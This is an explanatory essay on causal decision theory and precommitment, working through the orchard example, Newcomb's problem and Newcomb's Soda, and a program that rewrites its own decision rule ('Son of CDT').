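# Causal decision theory and precommitment: why the policy it would choose in advance differs from the act it recommends later

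## Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It recommends the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the option cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty depending on what the agent seems likely to do. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends the option with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent choosing it.

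CDT faces a separate difficulty when an agent can plan ahead. Suppose that in the morning the agent uses CDT to choose the best of all the policies it could follow that day. In some situations, when the agent applies CDT again in the evening, the theory recommends a different act from the one it planned. The agent has made no mistake in the meantime, and its preferences may not have changed. Philosophers disagree about whether this gap counts against CDT and about what the agent should do when it occurs.

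### Two readings of "if"

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. If she studies, she will have no fun, and passing has utility 1 and failing −8. If she does not study, she will have fun, and passing has utility 5 and failing −2. She should study, because studying has expected utility 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, while not studying has 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6.

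Both theories fit a single formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and U is the agent's utility function. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the same "if", and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, puts an explicit placeholder in that position. EDT and CDT differ only in what they put there. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), the agent's credence in S on the supposition that it does A. CDT uses a causal probability, which measures how likely S would be if the agent were to bring A about. For a state that the act cannot affect, the causal probability is P(S), the agent's unconditional credence in S. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write out both rules for an agent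 with a hidden state behind its choice, and the rules differ only in that EDT uses P(s | a) where CDT uses P(s).

For the student the two readings agree, because studying causes passing. They disagree when an act is a symptom of a state but doesn't influence it. Schwarz's textbook uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. A person who believes the story might have credence 0.8 in cancer given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Under EDT, smoking is then worth −7 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, she uses the same credence in cancer, c, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so she should smoke, because smoking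 is better by 1 whatever c is.

David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT makes explicit what the agent holds fixed. He divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The agent weights the hypotheses by its credences and picks the act with the highest average value. Each dependency hypothesis is specific to an agent at a particular time. Most of the trouble with planning arises because what depends on the agent's acts at nine in the morning may no longer depend on them by the afternoon.

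### Why a good plan is normally still good on arrival

A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might face. Everitt and colleagues formally define it as a function from all past acts and observations to the next act. An agent can judge a policy *ex ante*, before the relevant prediction or observation, or judge the act it prescribes *ex post*, afterwards. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the ex ante standpoint in terms of what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point.

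For most decisions the two standpoints give the same answer, and a small example shows why. An orchard grower has a crop worth 50. Running heaters overnight costs 10 and saves the crop whatever the weather, so heating is worth 40. Without heaters, she keeps the full 50 if there is no frost and gets 0 if there is. At six in the evening the weather service will either issue a frost warning or stay silent. She thinks the probability of a warning is 0.3. Frost follows 80% of warnings and occurs on 10% of nights without one. Not heating is therefore worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 after a warning and 0.9 × 50 = 45 after silence, while heating is worth 40 in either case.

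Four policies are open to her in the morning:

| Policy | Worth after a warning (probability 0.3) | Worth after silence (probability 0.7) | Value in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only after a warning | 40 | 45 | 43.5 |
| Always heat | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never heat | 10 | 45 | 34.5 |
| Heat only after silence | 10 | 40 | 31 |

The best policy tells her to do, in each branch, exactly what she will find best when she gets there. That is no accident of the numbers. The value of a policy is a sum with one term per branch:

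V(policy) = Σ P(branch) × EU(what the policy prescribes in that branch)

What she does after a warning affects only the warning term, so she can maximize the total by maximizing each term separately. The factor 0.3 multiplies both the 40 and the 10, so it doesn't change which is larger. When the warning arrives, she updates her credences by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, and this only removes the factor. In the morning, heating contributed 12 to the total through this branch and not heating contributed 3. In the evening, she divides both by 0.3 and gets 40 and 10.

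This agreement is called dynamic consistency. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes it as harmony between preferences over contingent plans and preferences once the planned-for contingency has occurred. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, gives a sharper version: an agent could rationally settle on a plan in advance, sure of following it, if and only if it could rationally choose what the plan prescribes at each step. He says one might expect this to hold if the agent's ranking of possible worlds stays the same throughout, the agent conditionalizes and knows that it does, and it knows that it will choose rationally at every step.

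The grower meets all of those conditions, but the calculation above also assumed that her conduct in one branch doesn't affect what happens in another or how likely the branches are. Suppose the electricity company is short of power on cold nights. At noon it accurately estimates which growers will leave their heaters off after a warning, and it pays those growers 20 if no warning comes that evening. A policy of never heating is still worth 10 after a warning, but without one it is worth 45 + 20 = 65. Its value in the morning rises to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 65 = 48.5, compared with 43.5 for heating only after a warning. Since the policy she chooses in the morning influences the estimate at noon, CDT counts the payment among its effects. If a warning then comes, she receives no payment that night whatever she does, and heating is worth 40 while not heating is worth 10, so the policy that was best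 in the morning now prescribes the worse act.

### What the agent is maximizing

Decision theorists have no standard term for the quantity that a decision rule maximizes at a given time, so we will use a descriptive label, the agent's optimization target. It depends on what the agent treats as beyond its influence, the probabilities it assigns, and what its utility function refers to. Changing any one of these can reverse a ranking of options, even if the other two stay the same.

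At two in the afternoon, the company has made its estimate and the weather service has not yet reported, so the grower's probabilities for warning and frost are the same as in the morning. But she can no longer affect the estimate. Whatever probability she gives to receiving the payment, it adds the same amount to the expected value of every policy, so heating only after a warning is again ahead of never heating, by 43.5 to 34.5. The ranking has reversed before any news arrived. "Ex ante" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies how early. Cooper and colleagues make the same caveat about predictions in general, noting that the policy CDT favors in advance depends on which earlier moment one takes and on how the predictor works.

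*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses a two-person game from Edward McClennen with the same feature. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then cooperates or exploits. If Row trusts and Column cooperates, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts and Column exploits, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. If Row plays safe, Column gets 2 by exploiting and 1 by cooperating. Column does better by exploiting whatever Row does, so Row foresees this and plays safe, leaving Column with 2. Column would therefore benefit from a visible commitment to cooperate, even one that reduced its payoff from 3 to 2.8. Column prefers 4 to 3 both before and after Row moves, but it might influence Row's move only beforehand.

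A change in credences can be enough to make the later act differ from the policy chosen in advance. Suppose, unrealistically, that the grower could still influence the company's estimate after hearing the warning. Doing so would gain her nothing, because the payment comes only on silent nights and her credence that tonight is silent has dropped from 0.7 to 0. She has learned something true and responded to it properly. Credences can also change for the worse. In Meacham's example, an agent knows that a coin landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet. She now wants her later self to bet on heads whatever that self believes.

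The third ingredient covers two kinds of change. In the more obvious kind, the agent comes to want something else, like Meacham's person who values everyone's happiness today but expects to care only about money later, or Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind. In the less obvious kind, the wording of the utility function stays the same but what it refers to changes. Take an agent that maximizes "whatever I receive today and tomorrow". On Monday it plans to accept 5 on Tuesday rather than wait for 8 on Wednesday, because Wednesday is outside its window. On Tuesday the window includes Wednesday, so the agent waits. Everitt and colleagues note that a sliding horizon of fixed length produces this kind of inconsistency and that a fixed end date does not. What "I" and "my" refer to can shift in the same way if an agent is unsure which of several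 people or copies it is.

We can call any such change over time "optimization target drift". The grower's target drifts although she cares about the same money all day. She would describe what she wants in the same terms at nine, at two and at six, so it would be misleading to say that her goals changed in the way Ulysses's did.

### A lock and a resolution

The obvious remedy is for the grower to bind herself in the morning. Meacham distinguishes two things this might mean. On the first understanding, the agent has a binding act in addition to her ordinary acts, and it leads to the same outcome as following some course of action would have. Meacham pictures the agent's possible choices as a branching tree. A full binding act lets her skip straight to one of the endpoints, while a partial one cuts off certain later branches and leaves the rest open. On the second understanding, she has willpower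 rather than extra options, so she can form a plan and will then invariably carry it out.

A timer lock that keeps the heaters off after a warning is a partial binding act. Fitting it before noon raises the value of her day from 43.5 to 48.5, so according to CDT she should pay up to 5 for it. At two in the afternoon, the lock would be worth −9, because it could no longer affect the estimate and would only keep her from saving the crop.

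Willpower gives her none of this if she always does what CDT recommends. Meacham argues that if her plan agrees with CDT at every step, willpower leads her to the same outcome she would have reached without it, and that if her plan departs from CDT at some step, she cannot carry out that step and still always follow CDT. In the orchard, the grower may resolve at breakfast not to heat during the warning. At six o'clock heating is worth 40 and not heating 10, so she heats if she follows CDT. The company had predicted this at noon, so her resolution left the value of her day unchanged at 43.5.

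A strong enough resolution may itself be a lock. Meacham suggests that an iron-willed agent who decides on a plan has perhaps in effect chosen an act that leads directly to the plan's outcome, in which case she belongs with the agents who have extra options. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the capacity to make resolutions that carry through with no chance of reconsideration, and he likens such a resolution to pressing a button. A resolution therefore counts as a lock if it leaves no decision to make when the time comes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough* gives the example of a phone. Shutting it in a safe with a time lock puts it out of use tomorrow, whereas a remembered promise not to touch it is only a recommendation from one's past self, which one must still decide whether to follow. The same contributor adds that locks can be dangerous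 because they hold even when unexpected information shows the commitment to have been a bad idea.

### Wanting to be bound and acting as if bound

Precommitment, strictly speaking, is an earlier step that settles the later act, in this case the lock. To act *as if* precommitted is to choose now what one would earlier have bound oneself to do, although no binding took place. CDT supports the first but not the second, though the two are easy to confuse. In the morning it recommends buying the lock because of what the lock would cause. In the evening, with no lock on the heaters and the warning on the radio, leaving them off would lower her expected payoff by 30 and cause nothing good in return. CDT therefore recommends turning them on, even though she would have paid for a lock that morning.

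Defenders of CDT don't see this difference as a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which the theory evaluates only options the agent directly controls, meaning those it can adopt immediately and at will. Nobody can adopt a sequence of future choices in that way. It may be rational to cultivate a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Schwarz goes further and compares one's future acts to those of another person: a plan that one cannot impose on that person is no guide to what one should do now.

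Yudkowsky takes the other side, though he grants the causal decision theorist's reply that deciding early and deciding late have different effects, so no preference is really reversed. He proposes to judge by outcomes. If people who commit early and people who simply choose the same act on the spot end up equally well off, apart from the expense of committing, then needing the commitment is a sign that something is wrong with the rule. In the orchard case, a company that predicts accurately pays the grower who would leave her heaters off unprompted just as it pays the one who bought the lock, and the first grower has saved the cost of the lock. A defender of CDT will answer that only the grower who bought the lock caused her own payment. Yudkowsky admits that at this stage he has not justified judging by outcomes alone, and a defender of CDT has no reason to accept that standard without further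 argument.

To act as if bound, an agent has to depart from CDT in two ways, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes. She has to choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and she has to stop conditioning on what she has observed. Neither change is enough alone. If the grower evaluates whole policies at six o'clock but takes the warning into account, she gives no weight to the branch where no warning comes, and she heats. To act as if bound, she has to rank policies by the credences she had at nine, before she heard the warning, and then leave the crop unheated. Bermúdez (2010) sees a general conflict here for theories that tell agents to stick to their plans, because sticking to the plan looks compelling from a different standpoint than the one in which the agent has to act. The grower can agree at six that the plan was the best one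 available at nine, but she still needs a reason to follow it now, when the only thing left to decide is whether to heat.

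## Newcomb's problem announced in advance

Newcomb's problem shows the gap between policy and act more simply than the orchard does, because no news arrives between the planning and the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied her, then put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty otherwise. She knows these rules and knows that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

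In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the game only when the boxes are in front of her. Suppose instead that she learns the rules at 9 a.m., the predictor makes its forecast and prepares the box at noon, and she chooses at 6 p.m. Assume each extra dollar is worth the same to her, so dollars can serve as utilities.

### The choice at nine and the choice at six

At nine, the policy she settles on will influence the forecast, so CDT counts the contents of the opaque box among its effects. The two policies are worth:

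One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

CDT therefore favors the one-box policy by $979,000.

At six, the million is either in the box or not. Let p be her credence that it is there. One-boxing is then worth p × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. She can also reach this result without probabilities. If the box is full, two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it is empty, it gets her $1,000 rather than nothing. EDT, however, still assigns 990,000 to one-boxing and 11,000 to two-boxing at six, so it recommends one box at both times.

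CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever p is, but the amount she expects to win depends heavily on p. If she knows that she follows CDT and will take both boxes, she should think the predictor has probably noticed this too, so her p is 0.01. She then takes both boxes expecting $11,000, nearly certain that the opaque one is empty.

### What a lock is worth

Suppose that at nine someone offers her a device that will force her to take only the opaque box. She foresees that without it she will two-box, so her expected payoff is $11,000. With it, her expected payoff is $990,000 minus the price. According to CDT, she should buy the device at any price below $979,000. This assumes that the predictor predicts a committed agent's choice as accurately as an uncommitted agent's, which Yudkowsky stipulates in his version of the case.

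For a predictor with accuracy a, the device is worth

(2a − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000.

At 90% accuracy this comes to $799,000, and it reaches zero only when the accuracy falls to 50.05%, so a CDT agent has a reason to pay for a lock even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

At one minute past noon, the device is worth −$1,000 to her. It can no longer affect the forecast and would only keep her from taking the visible money, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid having it fitted.

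One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on these prices. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. A bound agent only carries out her plan, so he holds that a rational agent might end up one-boxing this way but could not rationally decide to one-box with the boxes in front of her.

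### What changes at noon

The agent's utilities are the same all day. At both nine and six she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. She has also observed nothing informative, since the opaque box is shut and the predictor has told her nothing. She knows that noon has passed, but this matters only because it means she can no longer affect the forecast.

CDT's recommendation changes at noon because the probabilities it uses change. Before noon, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 if an agent commits to one-boxing and 0.01 if she commits to two-boxing. After noon, CDT uses her single credence p that the box is full, whichever act she is considering. (This is less simple if the predictor works by simulating her, since she might be the simulation.) What she is optimizing has changed because she now treats the box's contents as fixed, whereas in the morning she could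 still influence them.

Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases such as the smoking gene, where most people agree that one should ignore the correlation and smoke. Many two-boxers think there is no relevant difference. Yudkowsky answers that the cases differ in the value of precommitment. A CDT agent who heard of the game early enough would pay heavily to bind herself to one-boxing. She would never pay to bind herself not to smoke, because whether she has the gene was settled before she could make any commitments. So the two cases differ even by the standards of CDT, but this does not yet show that she should one-box at six.

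### Whether a preference has reversed

An agent who pays to restrict her own later choice looks inconsistent, like Ulysses at the mast. Yudkowsky gives a financial example based on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices known since the 1950s. Many people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 34% chance of surviving the opening round of a game. A survivor receives $2,400 if a switch is set to Y, and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if it is set to X. The switch starts at Y. Before the round, the person pays a penny to move it to X. If they survive, they pay another penny to move it back, so they have spent two cents to leave the switch where it started.

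A causal decision theorist can reply that nothing like this happens in Newcomb's problem. Committing to one box at nine means that the agent will receive only the opaque box, but it also makes the predictor likely to fill that box. Choosing one box at six has only the first effect. Because she is comparing different consequences at the two times, she can prefer to commit to one box at nine and to take both at six without changing how she values any consequence.

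The penny trade also fails to exploit her. Suppose she buys the lock at nine, and at six a stranger offers her a key for $500. If the predictor foresaw the sale, the lock was never a real commitment and she should not have bought it. Otherwise, she probably collects the million, and the key lets her take the extra $1,000. She pays $500 for something worth $1,000 to her, whereas the person with the switch paid to return to the starting point.

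Yudkowsky's proposal to judge by outcomes depends on a property he calls *time-invariance*. A problem is time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome regardless of when she decided on it. He counts paying for an early commitment as a sign of dynamic inconsistency only in such problems. McClennen's trust game may not be time-invariant, since Row might be unable to tell whether Column has privately resolved to cooperate. Newcomb's predictor, however, predicts one-boxing equally well whether agents decide on the spot or commit in the morning. Both groups average $990,000, before subtracting what the second group paid for the lock.

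A causal decision theorist will still object that only the agents who committed early caused themselves to get the million dollars. Yudkowsky tries to show that this defense proves too much by constructing a case in which evidential decision theory (EDT) needs the same kind of excuse.

### Newcomb's Soda

In Newcomb's Soda, a participant in a clinical trial will drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. Chocolate Soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda creates one for vanilla. She cannot tell which soda she drank, and afterwards she chooses one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 when the study ends, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had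 drunk Vanilla Soda.

When the ice cream arrives, an agent's choice of chocolate is evidence that she drank the soda that earns $1,000,000. EDT values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000, so it recommends chocolate. If she could commit before the soda was randomly assigned, her commitment would be no evidence about which soda she would get. Committing to vanilla would be worth 501,000 and committing to chocolate 500,000. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to be forced to eat the vanilla that she would otherwise turn down. CDT recommends vanilla at both times.

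| Problem | Theory | Best commitment in advance | Best choice on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT | One box | Two boxes |
| Newcomb's problem | EDT | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's Soda | CDT | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Newcomb's Soda | EDT | Vanilla | Chocolate |

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them one-boxed, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. He admits the sample is small. Still, the three one-boxers made the pair of choices that both theories would have had them commit to in advance but that neither recommends on the spot.

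A defender of evidential decision theory could say that the agent's preference has not really reversed, because choosing vanilla gives her different evidence before and after she drinks the soda. Few causal decision theorists would accept this defense. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject it, we must also reject the causal decision theorist's defense that one-boxing has different effects before and after the forecast. In both cases, he says, the agent gets the same outcome no matter when she decides.

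But whether a choice has "the same outcome" early and late depends on how we compare outcomes. If we compare average winnings, Newcomb's problem is time-invariant, because early and late one-boxers both average $990,000. The soda trial is not, since people who choose vanilla on the spot average $101,000, while people who committed to it before drinking would average $501,000. On this test, EDT's change of recommendation is excusable. If we instead ask what a particular person would have received had she decided at a different time, the soda trial is time-invariant, because she would have had the same soda and the same money. Newcomb's problem is not, since an agent facing an empty box would get nothing if she one-boxed at six, but would probably have got the million had she committed at nine. On this test, CDT's change of recommendation is excusable instead.

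Yudkowsky needs another test to find both theories inconsistent, and he says he worries that he may be assuming the conclusion. He looks at how a problem produces its payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs depend on the agent only through the kind of choice she makes, first when the predictor examines her and again when she picks up the boxes. He calls such problems *decision-determined*. On this view, a late decision to one-box reveals the same kind of chooser as an early one, and the predictor responds to both in the same way. The soda assignment, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's decision at all.

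This distinction is clear and answers Nozick's question. But a causal decision theorist can accept it and still say that by six o'clock, the kind of chooser she was at noon is a fact about the past, as fixed as a gene. The argument for dynamic inconsistency works only if a choice at six can count as settling what the predictor found at noon, which CDT denies. Yudkowsky is open about this premise, but he gives causal decision theorists no independent reason to accept it.

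Yudkowsky has a more secure argument that CDT lacks reflective stability. If the agent could rewrite her own decision rule at nine, CDT would favor adding an exception for this game, because the exception would cause the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky allows that an agent who valued her way of thinking above any sum of money might refuse. He also denies that wanting to change one's rule always counts against it. In one example, a superintelligence threatens to kill a person's daughter unless the parent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. A good decision rule would recommend its own replacement there. Whether CDT's instability counts against it therefore depends on whether Newcomb's predictor is unfair in the same way.

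### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers leave with far more money than two-boxers, and CDT agents can predict this as well as anyone. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) considered the resulting challenge to CDT: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? They replied that if someone who is good at predicting behavior rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will do well. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act caused the reward. He also pointed out that there were no millions for the two-boxers to take when they made their choice.

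James Joyce developed this reply in 1999 through two characters, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes at length. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she wishes she were the type to refuse it, since she would then have been rich. But she is wishing for Irene's opportunities, and if she had them she would still think it better to take the extra $1,000. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run rather than the wealth they have. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer always adds to what she would otherwise have received the $1,000 that a one-boxer forgoes.

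Meacham finds the standard reply unsatisfying. It shows that causal decision theorists can consistently dismiss the one-boxers' wealth, but an evidential decision theorist will deny that an act can be irrational if it is predictably pre-rewarded. Yudkowsky objects to the suggestion that the predictor is biased against rational people. The superintelligence with the alphabetical rule cares how people reach their decision. Newcomb's predictor, as he describes it, cares only what the decision is, and would give the million to someone who one-boxed because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary. (Nozick's original predictor was less impartial, and left the box empty for anyone it expected to toss a coin.)

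Another way to defend CDT is to find cases where EDT leaves people poorer. Gibbard and Harper use a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Meacham also reports a case by Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT favors the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and should expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and should expect to gain $7.

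The evidential decision theorist could have avoided this loss by binding herself to the Yankees before the first announcement. A CDT agent who hears of Newcomb's problem at nine can protect herself in the same way and also leave rich, if someone will sell her a way to bind herself. The challenge is harder for her to answer when the prediction comes before she can commit to anything. *Richness and rationality* supports the view, which it also attributes to Lewis, that the challenge does not settle the dispute over CDT. Within Newcomb's problem that seems right, because both sides agree about who will be rich but disagree about whether the rich agent's act deserves the credit.

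An argument for judging decision rules by success would have to come from outside the problem, and Greene (2013) offers one in *Rationality and Success*. He thinks practical rationality consists in reliably producing what we value, given our beliefs, much as some philosophers think justified belief consists in reliably reaching the truth. He argues that standard decision theory makes agents less successful than they could be because it gives special status to the moment of decision. Under his alternative, "inceptive maximization", the agent should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. If the game begins at nine, she should one-box at six even without a lock. Someone who accepts CDT's verdict at six will reject this account of rationality, but Greene does give a general reason for preferring the earlier standpoint.

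### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should one-box without giving up CDT. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, but came to see the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality as self-pitying. His argument depends on separating the agent's decision from her act. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention and causes the act. Standard causal diagrams of Newcomb's problem include the act, the prediction and the money, but omit the decision.

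The act and the prediction are strongly correlated although neither causes the other, so Spohn infers that they have a common cause. Ellery Eells had already suggested this in 1982, taking the cause to be some unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. On his account, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should still take both boxes. Spohn instead proposes that the decision itself is the common cause, leading first to the prediction and later to the act. If so, deciding to one-box probably causes the box to be full, and CDT recommends that decision by the same expected payoffs, 990,000 to 11,000.

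Spohn compares this with a variation on the smoking story. In the original version, he agrees with CDT that one should smoke. In the variation, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn regards his view as a form of CDT because it takes account of a correlation between an act and an earlier event only when the agent's decision causes both. If we leave the decision out of the diagram, an arrow remains from the act back to the prediction. Spohn says this arrow only records the common cause, although it looks like backward causation.

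The argument requires a decision made before noon that lasts until six. Spohn counts an agent as decided only if she intends to keep to her decision and refuses to reconsider it. From her own point of view, she can decide about each act only once, because if she expects to decide again later, she has not decided yet. When the game is announced in advance, an agent who can make such a decision can lock in her choice without paying to do so. If she instead expects to reconsider at six, she has not locked in anything, and a decision made then comes too late to cause the forecast.

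Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that we bind ourselves to one-box blindly in any future Newcomb problem, even if we never expect to meet one. This reading has some basis, since Spohn's agent simply acts when the time comes. But Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates in front of the boxes. He does not ask her to separately bind herself. The predictor could have foreseen her choice by observing how consistently rational she was.

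Spohn needs this suggestion for the usual version of the problem, in which the agent learns the rules only after the forecast. He admits that it sounds strange to say someone has decided a question she has never considered, and that this may be the weak part of his account. He replies that we have many beliefs we have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. However, this comparison does not show which choice a rational agent is already committed to. If she has always followed CDT as most of its defenders understand it, the predictor would have found a settled disposition to take both boxes.

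## A prediction made before the agent could commit

A lock limits what the agent can do but doesn't change her decision rule, so once the boxes are in front of her she would pay to remove it. An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would avoid this conflict, because by the time it faced the boxes it would want to take only one. People can't reliably do this, but a computer program might be able to, and much of the writing on this question is about programs.

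Whether the rewriting earns the agent a million dollars depends on where the predictor got its information.

### Two scans and one rewrite

Suppose the agent is a program that follows CDT. At 6 p.m. a predictor scans its code. At 7 p.m. the agent gets a single chance to replace its decision rule with any other. At 8 p.m. a second predictor scans it. Later that evening it plays Newcomb's problem once with each predictor, for the usual sums, and it knows which predictor it is playing. Both predictors are right 99% of the time. The first achieves this by working out from the 6 p.m. code how the agent will rewrite itself at 7. (Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an essay from a website of long explanatory articles, uses the same sequence of events, set in the morning.)

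At seven the agent compares the successors it could turn itself into. Let p be its credence that the early predictor's box will be full. That predictor works only from the 6 p.m. scan, which the agent can no longer affect, so CDT uses the same p for every successor. The late predictor will scan the rewritten code, so the probability that its box will be full is 0.99 if the successor one-boxes against it and 0.01 if the successor two-boxes.

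| Against the 6 p.m. predictor | Against the 8 p.m. predictor | Expected winnings, judged at 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | One box | p × 1,000,000 + 991,000 |
| One box | One box | p × 1,000,000 + 990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | p × 1,000,000 + 12,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | p × 1,000,000 + 11,000 |

If the agent keeps CDT, it will take both boxes each time, which is worth $(p × 1,000,000 + 12,000). Its best option is to one-box against the late predictor and two-box against the early one. Whatever p is, that beats keeping CDT by $979,000 and beats one-boxing against both predictors by $1,000.

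The CDT agent can agree that the early predictor foresaw the rewrite and still write an exception for that predictor into its successor. If the agent turns itself into something that always one-boxes, the predictor has very probably foreseen this and filled the box, which seems to remove any reason for the exception. But by seven o'clock the scan is in the past, and the agent's choice of successor can't affect what is in the box. Whether the box is full or empty, the exception earns an extra $1,000. The agent is facing Newcomb's problem an hour after the scan, and it chooses between successors by the same reasoning it would use to choose between boxes.

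An EDT agent would find the objection convincing. It would treat its choice of successor as evidence about the early box, and so value the successor that always one-boxes at $1,980,000 and the one with the exception at $1,001,000. Arbital points out that the two predictors have the same knowledge, since both expect the agent to arrive with the same rewritten rule. They differ only in whether the rewrite helped cause that knowledge.

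A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning knows that it will write the exception and that the early predictor has probably foreseen this. It therefore sets p at 0.01 and expects $1,001,000 from the evening. Agents that one-box both times average $979,000 more. A causal decision theorist will say, as in the original problem, that the agent could have done nothing at seven to get this money.

### Son of CDT

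Arbital uses the name "Son-of-CDT" for the rule that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow. It describes the rewritten agent as using logical decision theory for correlations that arise after the rewrite and CDT for those that arose before it. Logical decision theory is a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's model.

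This has odd results in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Son of CDT cooperates with a selfish clone made at eight but defects against one made at six, even though the clone made at six also gets the chance to rewrite itself at seven and ends up with exactly the same rule.

The cutoff depends on whether the rewrite influenced the information the predictor used, not on when the prediction was made. Suppose a predictor scans the agent at six, before the rewrite, but doesn't make its prediction until nine. The successor still two-boxes, because the rewrite had no influence on the scan. If the predictor relied instead on a second scan, taken at half past seven, after the rewrite, the successor would one-box.

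According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents the successor creates will keep the original cutoff. If the successor designs a replacement at midnight, it treats its choice as controlling the 8 p.m. scan, so it has no reason to make an exception for that scan. A CDT agent that first rewrote itself at midnight would set the cutoff at midnight and two-box against both predictors, so CDT agents have a reason to rewrite themselves early.

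In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) attribute the cutoff to drift in CDT's "optimization target". They argue that at any time t, CDT recommends a successor that will forever maximize CDT's target at time t.

In the timeline, the rewrite fixes the target the agent had at 7 p.m. The successor values money exactly as the original did. Unlike the original, it will still agree at ten o'clock with the plan it had at seven, although one could also read its indifference to earlier correlations as a loss of values.

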